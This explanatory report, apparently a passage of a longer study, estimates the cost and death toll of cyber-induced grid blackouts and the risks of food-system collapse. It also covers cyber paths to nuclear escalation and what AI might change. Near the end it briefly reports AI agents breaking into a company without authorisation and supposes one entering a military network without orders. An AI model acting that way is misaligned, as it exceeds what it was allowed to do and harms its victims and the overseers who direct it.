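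Power returns gradually, so Lloyd's calculates the average number of days without power for each version of the scenario. Multiplying that average by the 93 million people affected gives a total in person-days, so the scenario can be compared with GovAI's.

| Blackout | People | Days without power | Person-days | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | 50 million | Up to 4 | Up to 200 million | $4–10 billion |
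| Lloyd's, mildest version | 93 million | 3.78 | 350 million | $61 billion |
| Lloyd's, middle version | 93 million | 8.08 | 750 million | $130 billion |
| Lloyd's, extreme version | 93 million | 13.83 | 1.29 billion | $223 billion |
| GovAI | 100 million | 7 | 700 million | $100 billion |

Lloyd's and GovAI give similar estimates of the cost of a blackout of a given size. The Lloyd's figures work out at about $173 per person-day in 2015 dollars, and GovAI's at about $143. The larger sums that people quote from *Business Blackout*, from $243 billion to over $1 trillion, are estimates of lost economic output over five years, so comparing them with GovAI's $100 billion exaggerates the disagreement.

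Both figures may be too high. The 2003 blackout cost $20 to $50 per person-day if everyone affected lost power for the full four days. Many people got power back sooner, so the true figure must be higher, and prices have risen since. Lloyd's took its costs from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria, which covered outages of up to 48 hours, and applied the 48-hour cost to outages lasting weeks. In the survey, businesses lost less per unit of undelivered electricity as an outage went on. If that cost keeps falling after 48 hours, a $100 billion loss would require an even larger blackout than GovAI estimates.

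The main disagreement is over how many targets attackers would have to hit. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* argues that the long outage in the Lloyd's scenario is implausible. If an attack destroyed 10% of generating capacity, it argues, operators could restart the undamaged stations, bring in reserves and restore more than 90% of service within about a day. To keep half the customers in the eastern United States without power for longer than that, attackers would have to damage 50% to 60% of the region's capacity, or about 400 generators.

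Lloyd's own assumptions partly support this criticism. In the mildest version of the scenario, the damaged power stations stay out of service for an average of 3.5 months, according to *Business Blackout Appendix 1* (2015). Yet 90% of the region has power within two weeks, so the grid can evidently run without them. Power stays off for so long mainly because utilities don't understand what destroyed the generators and are afraid to reconnect the others.

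That fear is realistic, and a similar fear kept Colonial Pipeline shut in 2021. The post's one-day recovery also looks optimistic for a hot afternoon, since its author reports that seven of 20 North American regions could run short of reserves under extreme conditions. But utilities would be under intense pressure to restore electricity, and fear alone seems unlikely to keep tens of millions of people without power for weeks unless something renewed that fear.

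The post therefore treats a repeated attack as more plausible than the destruction of 400 generators. The attackers destabilise the grid, wait until most of the power is back, and cause another blackout. Officials who reconnected too quickly the first time then become too cautious and insist on inspecting every site. This requires compromising fewer machines, but the attackers must stay hidden during an intense search. The author still considered it highly improbable in 2024, and there is no public record of anyone attempting it.

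GovAI's range of dozens to hundreds of targets covers both estimates, and its second pathway resembles the post's repeated attack. But the two analyses are not fully independent, because the post's acknowledgements include Matthew van der Merwe, a GovAI researcher, and Luca Righetti, who has since written for GovAI. Both analyses conclude that the attack is very hard, but their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if two separate teams had reached that conclusion.

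The difference from Lloyd's also reflects different aims. Leverett (2016), a co-author of the Lloyd's scenario, explained that the Cambridge centre had asked him what a catastrophic cyberattack would look like, so the team wrote a scenario and then calculated its cost. An insurer can use such a scenario to find out which policies would have to pay, even if the attack is unlikely. GovAI wanted to know what capabilities an attacker would need, so it derived the number of targets from its analysis instead of assuming it as part of a scenario.

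Lloyd's judged that its scenario fell within the 1-in-200-year events that insurers must be able to survive, but its historical data are poor. One entry in its list of past outages says that thunderstorms in July 2012 cut 330,000 megawatts from a single region, but the appendix gives the combined peak demand of that region and its neighbour as only 194,000 megawatts. The same entry lists more than 153 million customers as losing power, when only 93 million people lived in the two regions. This must be an error, and the appendix's estimates of how often large outages occur come from the same records.

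### Which attack should trigger safeguards?

AI developers have said they will apply stronger safeguards when their systems reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor basis for triggering costly safeguards designed for it. An AI system that let lower-skilled attackers coordinate an operation of this size would probably also enable more serious harm in other areas, so a developer that waited for this ability to appear could miss more urgent dangers.

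GovAI finds it unclear how AI affects the risk from the most capable states. These states may already have the capacity for such an attack, and fear of the response seems to hold them back in peacetime. Making the attack easier would not make that response less severe. Knake expects that a very damaging attack on the grid would probably lead to traditional military action. Even Lloyd's fictional attackers limit their targets to avoid "all out war".

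The restraint could still fail. Knake warns that attackers might wrongly expect to remain anonymous, or do more damage than they intended because health and safety systems failed along with the power. A state already at war with the United States would have much less reason to hold back. Alexander Fitzsimmons, then acting Undersecretary of Energy, told Semafor that hackers had probably already entered critical infrastructure networks and were waiting for "a time and place of their choosing". Better AI could give such a state more reliable ways to attack in a crisis, even if it gave the state no new reason to attack.

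GovAI considers attacks costing $10 billion qualitatively easier and thinks they may provide more useful thresholds. At its cost per person-day, $10 billion equals 70 million person-days without power, such as 10 million people for a week or 35 million for two days. That is still at least 400 times the outage caused by the 2015 attack in Ukraine. But the 2003 blackout caused roughly this much loss by accident, which suggests that an attacker might do so with a single cascade, without having to stop engineers from restarting the grid.

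A $10 billion threshold would also give developers an earlier warning, but they might have to impose expensive restrictions to prevent a loss comparable to NotPetya's, which society absorbed. GovAI still considers the $100 billion scenario useful for understanding the wider range of risks to infrastructure, including smaller attacks.

### Beyond a few weeks

Person-days are a good measure of a blackout's size but a poor guide to its danger. Ten million people without power for 70 days make the same total as 100 million for a week, but the ten million would run out of fuel, water and medicine long before the end. An attack would have to cut power for months to threaten a society's survival, and none of these three analyses describes such an attack. Even in the extreme version of the Lloyd's scenario, nine-tenths of the region has power again after four weeks.

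To keep a whole country dark for months, attackers would have to destroy critical equipment faster than engineers could replace or work around it, or keep regaining access after every repair. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* lists as unresolved whether hackers can disable a large generator or transformer for weeks or months, and whether such equipment is as hard to replace as people say.

The layout of the world's grids also limits how far a single cascade can spread. The mainland United States has three main grids, which exchange power only through links that don't pass on frequency disturbances. Other continents have their own grids. A blackout that starts in New York could spread across much of the eastern half of the country, but attackers would have to break into other grids separately to black out California, Europe or China as well.

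## What would happen to people if the power stayed off, and could society fail to recover?

The blackouts that researchers have studied most closely lasted hours or days and caused at most a few hundred extra deaths. Nobody has measured what several months without power would do to a modern country, so estimates for long outages come from models of food, fuel and farming. They suggest that nearly everyone could survive a blackout of a few weeks, but a year without power could cause famine. There is much less evidence on whether a society might never recover from such a famine.

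### Deaths in a ten-hour blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Power returned to parts of Spain by about 5 p.m., and by 7 the next morning the Spanish grid was meeting 99% of demand. Officials confirmed eight deaths, seven of them in Spain. Four were caused by substitutes for grid power, such as generators that filled a room with carbon monoxide and candles that started fires.

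Deaths like these are easy to connect to a blackout, but if an ambulance comes too late for someone having a heart attack, the records may show a death like any other heart attack. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) therefore estimated excess deaths. It used a statistical model, trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 and allowing for temperature, season, public holidays and COVID-19, to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout.

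Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. Almost all the excess came on the two later days, and women aged 85 or over accounted for more than half of it. Portugal had no clear excess. Over the whole week, Spain's estimate fell to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319, so it had no clear excess either. The estimate may have fallen because some very frail people died only a few days early. The longer period also includes more ordinary days, whose random variation could hide a real effect.

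Spain's official mortality monitoring produced a similar but less certain estimate. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval from −35 to 330. It compared this excess with those on the other days from 15 April to 11 May 2025 and on the same dates in five earlier years. Of the 162 days examined, 11 began a three-day period with a larger excess, so chance alone could have produced this one. The two studies also count largely the same deaths, so their agreement is less reassuring. They differ on which age group suffered most, with the monitoring system finding the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84.

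The August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States seems to have been deadlier for its size than Spain's. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research linking it to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths and a 122% rise in accidental ones. Spain's 167 extra deaths were nearly 5% of the roughly 3,500 deaths that the monitoring system expected over three days. Konstantinoudis and Riou put the rise at 2.4%, which is hard to reconcile with that total. They suggest that Spain's mild weather may explain part of the difference between the two blackouts. Smaller outages in New York between 2002 and 2014 raised deaths by 2% to 6%. A blackout in Tokyo during a 2019 typhoon came with a rise of about 11%, though the typhoon may itself have caused some of those deaths.

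### From ten hours to a week

In GovAI's $100 billion blackout scenario, 100 million people would lose power for a week, or 700 million person-days. One way to estimate the deaths is to assume that they rise in proportion to person-days without power. Mainland Spain has about 45 million people, so its ten-hour blackout amounted to roughly 19 million person-days, and the 167 deaths work out to about nine per million person-days. At that rate, GovAI's scenario would cause about 6,000 deaths.

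Other reasonable starting points give different totals.

| Starting point | Deaths if 100 million people lose power for a week |
| --- | --- |
| Spain, three days (167 deaths) | About 6,000 |
| Lower and upper limits of that estimate | About 1,000 to 11,000 |
| Spain and Portugal together, three days (173 deaths) | About 5,300 |
| Spain, whole week (72 deaths, possibly none) | About 2,700 |
| A 25% rise in all deaths, as in the 2003 non-accidental figure | About 4,300 |

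The last row uses the normal American death rate of about 2,500 a day for every 100 million people. At that rate, even 6,000 deaths would equal about two and a half days of ordinary deaths in the affected population. That would be a national disaster on the scale of a very severe heatwave, but it would not threaten the country's survival.

The true figure could be far higher because the calculation treats the seventh day without power as no worse than the first. As an outage continues, generators run out of fuel, water tanks empty and people finish their medicines. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021), a proposal for an emergency communication network, predicts that water and gas systems, hospitals, nursing homes and waste treatment would begin shutting down soon after a large blackout. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites a simulation in which power cuts after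 a hurricane reduced the resilience of a drinking-water system by nearly half. That score measures how well the system performs, not the share of people without water. A blackout during a heatwave or a hard frost would also kill more people than one in mild weather.

The death toll could also be far lower. Some of Spain's excess deaths may have been due to chance, and if the frailest people die in the first days, the death rate may fall afterwards. Over a week, people can also move in with relatives who have power, and operators can reconnect hospitals and pumping stations first. The calculation is useless for a blackout of several months, because by then the main danger would be hunger.

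### When food stops moving

Witnesses before the US Congress have claimed that a prolonged grid collapse could kill up to 90% of Americans through starvation, disease and social breakdown. The 2019 review *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* found no published model or primary source for this figure, which therefore deserves no weight as an estimate.

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models five connected systems that bring food to people: the electricity grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. Its system-dynamics model follows quantities that build up or run down over time and calculates how each affects the others. These connections matter because the failures make each other worse. Without electricity, fuel pumps stop, so drivers can't deliver food and workers can't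 reach the refinery, which makes fuel even scarcer.

If a fire shuts one factory, a company can usually buy from another. A blackout is harder to work around because it stops several parts of a supply chain at once, as Ivanov (2022) points out in the simulation study *Blackout and supply chains*.

Blouin and colleagues tested their model on Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and concluded that it predicted their effects well. This is a useful check, but the longest blackout lasted about a week, so the test supports the model's predictions for the first days much more than those for the tenth month. Venezuela was also already short of food, so the result may not apply to a richer country with more food in storage.

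They then modelled two disasters in the United States. In one, a cyberattack severely damages the grid and engineers restore it within a few weeks or months. People would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if the country shared its food fairly. In the other, an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere damages equipment across most of the mainland, and recovery takes a year, which could cause famine.

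Sharing food fairly would be difficult. People might hoard it, and lorries might not reach the places that had run out. If a country had exactly as much food as its people needed, everyone who took a double share would leave someone else with nothing. People could therefore starve in the cyberattack case too, even though the total supply is sufficient.

The famine result, however, applies to a nuclear pulse. It would apply to a cyberattack only if hackers could also keep the grid down for a year. A cyberattack would also leave most electronics outside the attacked networks working. Even in the most extreme version of the Lloyd's scenario, most of the power returns within four weeks, well within the range where Blouin and colleagues expect enough food.

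### Farming without industry

If industry stopped worldwide, countries would also be unable to grow as much food as they do now. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect on wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into small squares and measured how yields vary with fertiliser, manure, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then estimated yields using only the inputs that would be left without industry.

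In the first year, farmers could still run tractors, because the world stores about 147 million tonnes of diesel and farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Fertiliser and pesticide supplies would fall to roughly a tenth of normal, and irrigation with powered pumps would stop. Once the stocks ran out, farmers would have to plough with cattle and fertilise with manure.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss after stocks run out |
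| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Crop yields would fall most where farming is most industrial. They would eventually fall by about 48% in North America and Oceania and by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe, compared with about 26% in Africa. The African figure is among the least certain because much of the data there is missing and the model fits poorly where yields are already low.

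Moersdorf and colleagues think their overall estimates are probably too optimistic. Many farmers buy seeds bred for heavily fertilised fields, and few know how to farm with animals. The method also compares places that use tractors and fertiliser with places that have long managed without them, so it doesn't show the effect of losing them overnight. For rice, the model predicts that yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, so it hasn't fully separated the effect of each input. An earlier study that assumed yields would return to pre-industrial levels estimated a 60% drop.

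Even if harvests fell by half, half of humanity wouldn't necessarily starve, because farmers feed much of the world's maize and soya to animals and people could eat it instead. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses a pre-industrial yield of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare and concludes that it could feed everyone. A rough calculation narrowly supports this. The world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would produce about 2 billion tonnes. Eight billion people need about 1.5 billion tonnes if each eats 190 kilograms a year. The remaining half a billion tonnes would have to cover seed, spoilage, pests and food for working animals.

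Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) are much more hopeful. They conclude in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over. Current farmland couldn't do that at pre-industrial yields, so their result must depend on other changes, such as planting more land or growing crops with more calories per hectare. Those changes would take time, and global food reserves would last only four to seven months.

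Much of the food would also have to be imported. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applied these crop losses to the world's trade network and found that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports. For wheat, most would keep roughly the same trading partners, but a handful, including the United Kingdom and Ireland, might need entirely new ones.

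Jehn and colleagues' model optimistically assumes that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its harvest. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of grain, eats 80 and exports 20. If its harvest falls by 30%, the model has it still exporting 14 tonnes, leaving 56 for its own people. A real government would be tempted to keep all 70. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that such export bans could spread between countries even while the world has enough food. Jehn and colleagues also leave out the wider disruption that a loss of industry would cause, which might include ports being unable to load ships.

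### The argument for a permanent collapse

Denkenberger and colleagues argue that, beyond causing famine, losing electricity could end industrial civilisation, and that humanity might never rebuild it. Their argument has five steps.

1. A solar storm, a series of nuclear pulses, a coordinated cyberattack or some other disaster cuts off electricity across most of the world.
2. Oil wells, refineries, waterworks and factories stop. Without fuel, transport or phones, engineers can't get the parts they need to repair the grid.
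3. The world's stored food runs out before industry restarts.
4. People leave the cities in search of food and water, unrest spreads, and society splits into small groups that no longer cooperate beyond the clan.
5. The survivors never rebuild, or a later disaster such as an asteroid impact kills them before they do.

Denkenberger and colleagues give three reasons why rebuilding might fail. Industry has already used up the fossil fuels and ores that were easiest to reach, although landfills contain a lot of metal. The climate may not stay as stable as it has been for the past 10,000 years. Survivors might also lose technical knowledge for good. Even so, they think it unlikely that losing industry would directly cause human extinction.

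Their paper compares spending on preparation for such disasters with spending on AI safety, so they had to put numbers on these steps. They built two versions of their model. The first relies largely on Denkenberger's own estimates and a poll, and the second on Sandberg's estimates. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile ranges.

| Input | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance per year of a global loss of industry | 0.01% to 1% | 0.05% to 0.15% |
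| Humanity's long-term potential lost as a result | 3% to 30% | 5% to 10% |
| Chance per year of losing a tenth of the world's industry | 0.1% to 10% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Humanity's long-term potential lost as a result | 0.03% to 40% | 0.001% to 0.1% |

A 10% loss of potential can mean a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it. For a global loss of industry, multiplying the average values gives an expected loss of about 0.05% a year in the first version (0.3% times 16%) and 0.006% in the second (0.09% times 7%). The first estimate is about eight times the second, a modest difference for such an uncertain subject.

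For the loss of a tenth of industry, the two versions hardly resemble each other. The first gives an expected loss of about 0.4% a year (3% times 13%). Over a century, that would cost humanity about a third of its long-term potential, from disasters that each leave nine-tenths of the world's industry running. This is very hard to believe. The 13% comes from a survey about a 10% shortfall in food, which isn't the same disaster. Sandberg's ranges imply a loss several thousand times smaller. (The paper's text gives an average of 0.4% for the last input in the second version, but the range in the table implies about 0.03%.)

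The poll behind the first version is also weak evidence. Denkenberger and colleagues polled the audience after a presentation at a 2018 effective altruism conference. People chose from broad ranges, and half picked 10% to 100%, which the model recorded as 30%. Someone who thought recovery was almost hopeless therefore counted the same as someone who saw a one-in-eight chance of failure.

None of these probabilities is specific to cyberattacks. Denkenberger and colleagues knew of no quantitative estimate for a regional or global coordinated cyberattack. Their figure for a global loss of industry is based mainly on how often extreme solar storms may occur, so it isn't a good estimate of the risk from cyberattacks.

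Denkenberger is also a co-author of all the food, farming and trade studies described above except Ivanov's. He and several of the others work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that prepares for disasters like these. They have a professional reason to take the danger seriously, and the cost-effectiveness paper recommends funding the kind of work that ALLFED does. So far too few people with different assumptions have worked on the subject, but Blouin and colleagues have published their model for others to use, which makes it easier for such people to test the results.

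*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a useful standard for arguments like this one by requiring separate evidence for each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss, because evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the next. Denkenberger and colleagues describe the steps separately, but their model uses a single guess for everything after the loss of industry.

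### Separate grids and shared software

A solar storm can damage equipment across a continent, but hackers would have to break into each grid and learn how to keep it down. Knake calls a disruptive attack on the American grid alone "extremely difficult but not impossible", and a worldwide blackout would require similar success against dozens of countries at about the same time. A state that managed this would have to spare its own grid, and it would then have no foreign suppliers or customers. Groups that want civilisation to end are the most likely to want a worldwide collapse, but there is no sign that any of them has the resources of a leading state.

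Separate grids offer less protection if they run the same software. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 showed how quickly one fault can cross borders. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows so that it can watch for intruders. On 19 July the company sent its customers a faulty update, and computers that installed it crashed and couldn't restart properly. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines. These were fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents.

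CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half. This protected computers that hadn't installed it, but technicians had to repair many of the others by hand, one at a time. Many organisations recovered within a day or two, while some needed more than a week. An attacker who controlled the same update system could have done far more damage, for example by erasing the computers' disks or by waiting until the harmful code had also reached the backups.

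But no large blackout followed. Power companies use many kinds of control equipment, much of which doesn't run Windows or accept automatic updates. Operators patch industrial controllers slowly, which leaves them exposed to known flaws for months but also prevents a bad update from reaching all of them in an hour. The technicians repairing the computers also had electricity, phones and the internet. The outage is therefore good evidence that computers in many countries can fail together, but weak evidence that they could all stay down for months.

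### Restarting when everything is down

The second step of the collapse argument is that engineers can't repair the grid because everything they need has failed too. This is a real problem. Power companies partly depend on outside phone and internet networks to coordinate a restart, and those networks need power. *Talking After Lights Out* warns that a continuing cyberattack could block attempts to restart the grid and leave many people without power for days or weeks. Even this pessimistic estimate is much shorter than the year-long outage that leads to famine in Blouin and colleagues' model.

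A long blackout also makes it harder for the attackers to strike again. If the internet goes down with the power, they lose their connection to the machines they are targeting. Malware already inside a control system could still act on its own, but it couldn't receive new instructions when engineers changed their methods. Engineers could also disconnect the affected computers and operate equipment by hand where it still has manual controls.

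Manual operation could prevent a collapse without restoring normal life. Even a fifth of the usual electricity could help greatly if operators sent it to water pumps, refineries, food warehouses and transformer factories. People would have cold homes and no work, but the country would have fuel for food deliveries and spare parts for the grid. To cause a total loss of industry, attackers would have to prevent even this partial recovery almost everywhere for months.

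Physical damage would make it easier to keep the power off. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* reported in 2019 that a large transformer took 12 to 24 months to arrive from an American factory and nearly three years from abroad. Worldwide production was below 100 a year. If hackers could destroy several hundred, factories couldn't replace them quickly, especially without power. But it is unclear whether hackers can reliably destroy even one, and operators can often route power around a missing transformer.

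Outside aid is the other major obstacle to a collapse that begins in one country. Feeding every American for a year would take about 65 million tonnes of grain, a little over 2% of the world's cereal harvest. Other countries could find that much, but it would be expensive because they would also lose American exports. Getting it from the ports to people inland would be harder, and other countries would have to send fuel, generators and lorries as well as grain.

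Denkenberger and colleagues are unsure whether unaffected countries would help, do nothing or conquer the victim. Sandberg evidently expected help to matter, since he thought preparation would work better after a regional loss of industry than after a global one, when nobody outside could send aid. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concludes that even without industry, nearly everyone could have water, shelter, health care and transport in the short and medium term. This is an estimate of what is technically possible, and frightened people without working phones might not organise well enough to achieve it.

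### Would the survivors rebuild?

If all these protections failed and hundreds of millions of people died, it would be a global catastrophe with few precedents, but it would be existential only if the loss were permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery doesn't have to reproduce today's institutions or technology. A society that took 300 years to rebuild in some other form would still have recovered, though it would have suffered terribly.

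A cyberattack would leave survivors with much better materials than early industrial societies had. Dams, roads, mines, books, most solar panels and billions of tonnes of refined metal would still exist. The lack of easily extracted coal and oil would slow rebuilding, but people could start with equipment that still worked or could be repaired. It is hard to imagine losing all useful technical knowledge while libraries and many engineers survive on every continent.

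Survivors in places that use little fertiliser or machinery would keep more of their harvests than industrial countries would, even if they lost imported food and medicine. For a collapse to be permanent, something would have to prevent recovery in those places too, and it is unclear how a power cut or a famine in industrial countries could do that.

A cyberattack is therefore very unlikely to end humanity's prospects through a blackout alone. A long blackout could still be an existential risk factor if it weakened governments just as they faced another danger. Denkenberger and colleagues raise the possibility that losing even a tenth of the world's industry could cause enough instability to start a full-scale nuclear war. Such a war could begin while most of the world still had power, and its effects on the climate could destroy harvests in countries the hackers never attacked.

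## Could a cyberattack start a nuclear war?

Even without affecting any warheads, a cyberattack could contribute to a nuclear war by making a government believe, rightly or wrongly, that a nuclear attack was coming or that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate. This is most likely in a crisis, when leaders already fear an attack.

Nuclear-armed states rely on command systems made up of sensors that watch for missiles, centres where leaders decide, and links that carry orders to the forces. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) list ways hackers might interfere with these systems, such as blinding sensors, inserting false orders or blocking real ones. Whether any of this would work depends on details that governments keep secret. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, Lindsay stresses that getting into such a system remotely and controlling it undetected would be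 extremely hard, but he also warns that attempts could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis.

### False or missing warnings

Early-warning systems have raised false alarms without being hacked. Gartzke and Lindsay cite a declassified history that describes false launch warnings at the North American air defence command, caused by faulty computer parts, loose circuits and a nuclear-war training tape that someone had loaded into a live system. The staff caught these mistakes. An attacker might cause a similar alarm on purpose, but it would have to be convincing. Officers are more likely to dismiss a launch detected by one satellite if their radars show nothing.

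In the Chatham House report *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018), Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis worry that leaders could act on false information without knowing it is false. They also worry that once officers know an intruder has been inside a warning system, they can't fully rely on its true reports either.

Missing data could also frighten leaders, since a blank screen might mean a fault or the start of an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay quote the political scientist Stephen Cimbala, who fears that a state facing "a sudden burst of holes" in its warning system might fire first. They answer that a state might instead become more willing to compromise once it learned how vulnerable it was. There is little evidence for either reaction, but a false alarm is surely less dangerous outside a crisis, when leaders have good reason to doubt it.

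### Weapons that might not work

Gartzke and Lindsay's main argument is about break-ins that the target never discovers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because a state can show them off without making them much less useful. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Moscow and let satellites photograph its bases, which helped deter its enemies, who had little chance of stopping every missile. Cyber weapons lack this advantage because a state that reveals one loses it, which is the signalling paradox.

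Suppose two nuclear states are in a crisis, and one has secretly disabled the other's ability to send launch orders. Neither side sees a reason to back down, because the attacker expects no retaliation and the target thinks it can still launch its missiles. The attacker could correct the target's mistake by revealing the attack, but the target would then repair the system. The two states could therefore end up at war even though each is acting sensibly given what it knows.

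Gartzke and Lindsay work out what might happen in other cases.

| What the target finds | If nobody has broken in | If someone has broken in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | The two sides misjudge their strength, and war becomes more likely |
| A break-in it can't repair | It may give in to a bluff, or strike first | It may give in to real pressure, or strike first |
| A break-in it believes it has repaired | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

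The table is based on reasoning about incentives, since almost all the relevant data are secret. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* also assumes that the attack worked and that the attacker knows it. An attacker that wrongly believed it had disabled the missiles would be in even greater danger.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports on a war game in which 580 players faced a simulated nuclear crisis. Some had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command, some had a weakness in their own, and others had both or neither. Players with a cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, and this overconfidence was a greater danger than players' fear of their own weakness, which did not push them into immediate nuclear use. Players with a weakness were also more inclined to automate launches or to authorize commanders in advance to launch. President Eisenhower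 gave commanders such authority and worried about how they would interpret it. The players were not risking their own cities, so the game is only a rough guide to what real leaders would do.

States wanted this kind of advantage long before modern hacking. Gartzke and Lindsay describe CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme that an East German intelligence officer learned about from stolen documents. It included jamming Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders. Such a plan would make little sense without a strike on the missiles, because the Soviet Union would eventually restore its communications and expect the worst. The attacker would have only one chance and be tempted to use it before it disappeared.

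Gartzke and Lindsay consider the most dangerous pairing to be a strong state and a weaker one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger side is likely to break in and the weaker side is less likely to notice. They expect more stability between the United States and Russia, which are both harder to hack. North Korea had about a dozen bombs when they wrote and has built more since, but the United States and Russia hold more than 5,000 warheads each, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. A war between the United States and Russia would therefore threaten humanity more than one between the United States and North Korea, even though this mechanism is less likely to start it. A war in Korea could, however, draw in China or Russia.

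### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

Some military equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. For example, an American early-warning satellite can detect nuclear missiles and help defend a ship or an air base against conventional ones. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argues that this overlap could unintentionally turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

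China or Russia might attack the satellites only to help its conventional missiles get through, but Washington might conclude that a nuclear strike was next. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a government fears it will soon lose the sensors it needs to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and feels it has to act while they still work.

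Hackers might create the same fear without damaging anything. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), the security scholar Herbert Lin explains that spying and sabotage both start with an intruder finding a vulnerability and getting in. They differ in what the intruder does next, and one who came to spy can often install something destructive later. If the victim finds only the break-in, it has to guess the purpose from what it already believes about the intruder. In peacetime it will probably assume spying, but during a war over Taiwan the same code could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

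Attackers may not see how alarming their actions look. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* suggests that limited or reversible attacks on command systems will tempt states early in a crisis, because such attacks are invisible to outsiders and bring a military advantage. The attacker may consider such an attack cautious, but the target can't tell that it is limited or that the attacker plans to reverse it.

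This mechanism is probably the most plausible, because states already spy on each other constantly and no hacker would have to control a nuclear weapon. It does require nuclear powers to already be in a serious conflict. Much of the theory also comes from Americans, and officers in Moscow or Beijing may not react as scholars in Washington expect. *Entanglement*, by Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues, included Russian and Chinese specialists because the debate had been almost exclusively American.

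### Nuclear retaliation for a blackout

A government might also retaliate for an attack on civilians. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, American policy in 2016 warned that a massive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a military response, but neither threatened nor ruled out using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review went further, saying that "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure or nuclear command systems, could be grounds for nuclear use. The Biden administration's 2022 review still relied on nuclear weapons to deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very severe consequences.

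Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to actions against important state or military facilities if losing them would disrupt its nuclear forces. The doctrine doesn't mention hacking, but its wording could cover it. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

These threats are hard to believe for most cyberattacks. Even a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people might kill several thousand, while nuclear retaliation against another nuclear power could kill millions on both sides. Gartzke and Lindsay think the threats may still discourage the most extreme attacks. A more likely path to nuclear war starts with conventional retaliation, such as missile strikes on the attacker's bases. Once two nuclear powers were fighting, the dangers of blinded sensors and misread spying would be much greater.

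### What AI might change

AI's effect on these dangers is still conjecture, because no public test has measured how well a model could attack a nuclear command system. Tests on small simulated company networks are a poor substitute. AI might help more states break into a command system, or it might make hackers overconfident about a weapon they couldn't test, which is the problem the war game identified.

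Better defences might not calm a crisis either. A state that used AI to find more break-ins would be less likely to rely on missiles that no longer worked, but it would have more reasons to feel threatened. Gartzke and Lindsay's table suggests that finding break-ins helps most when the state can also repair the damage quickly.

AI could also leave leaders with less time to think. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council argues that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. He adds that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

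Identifying the attacker is often slow. France took about four weeks to blame Iran publicly for the attack on its refrigerators, while leaders facing a missile warning may have minutes to decide how to respond. Gartzke and Lindsay expect identification to be easier in a crisis because there are few plausible suspects, but this could also help a third party that wanted to frame one of them. If AI gave small groups the skills of a state, more groups could attempt this kind of deception.

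The attacker might be an AI agent acting without orders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. If such an agent entered a military network during a crisis, its developer's government would have to persuade a rival that nobody had ordered the intrusion. No public report describes an agent getting into a nuclear command system.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

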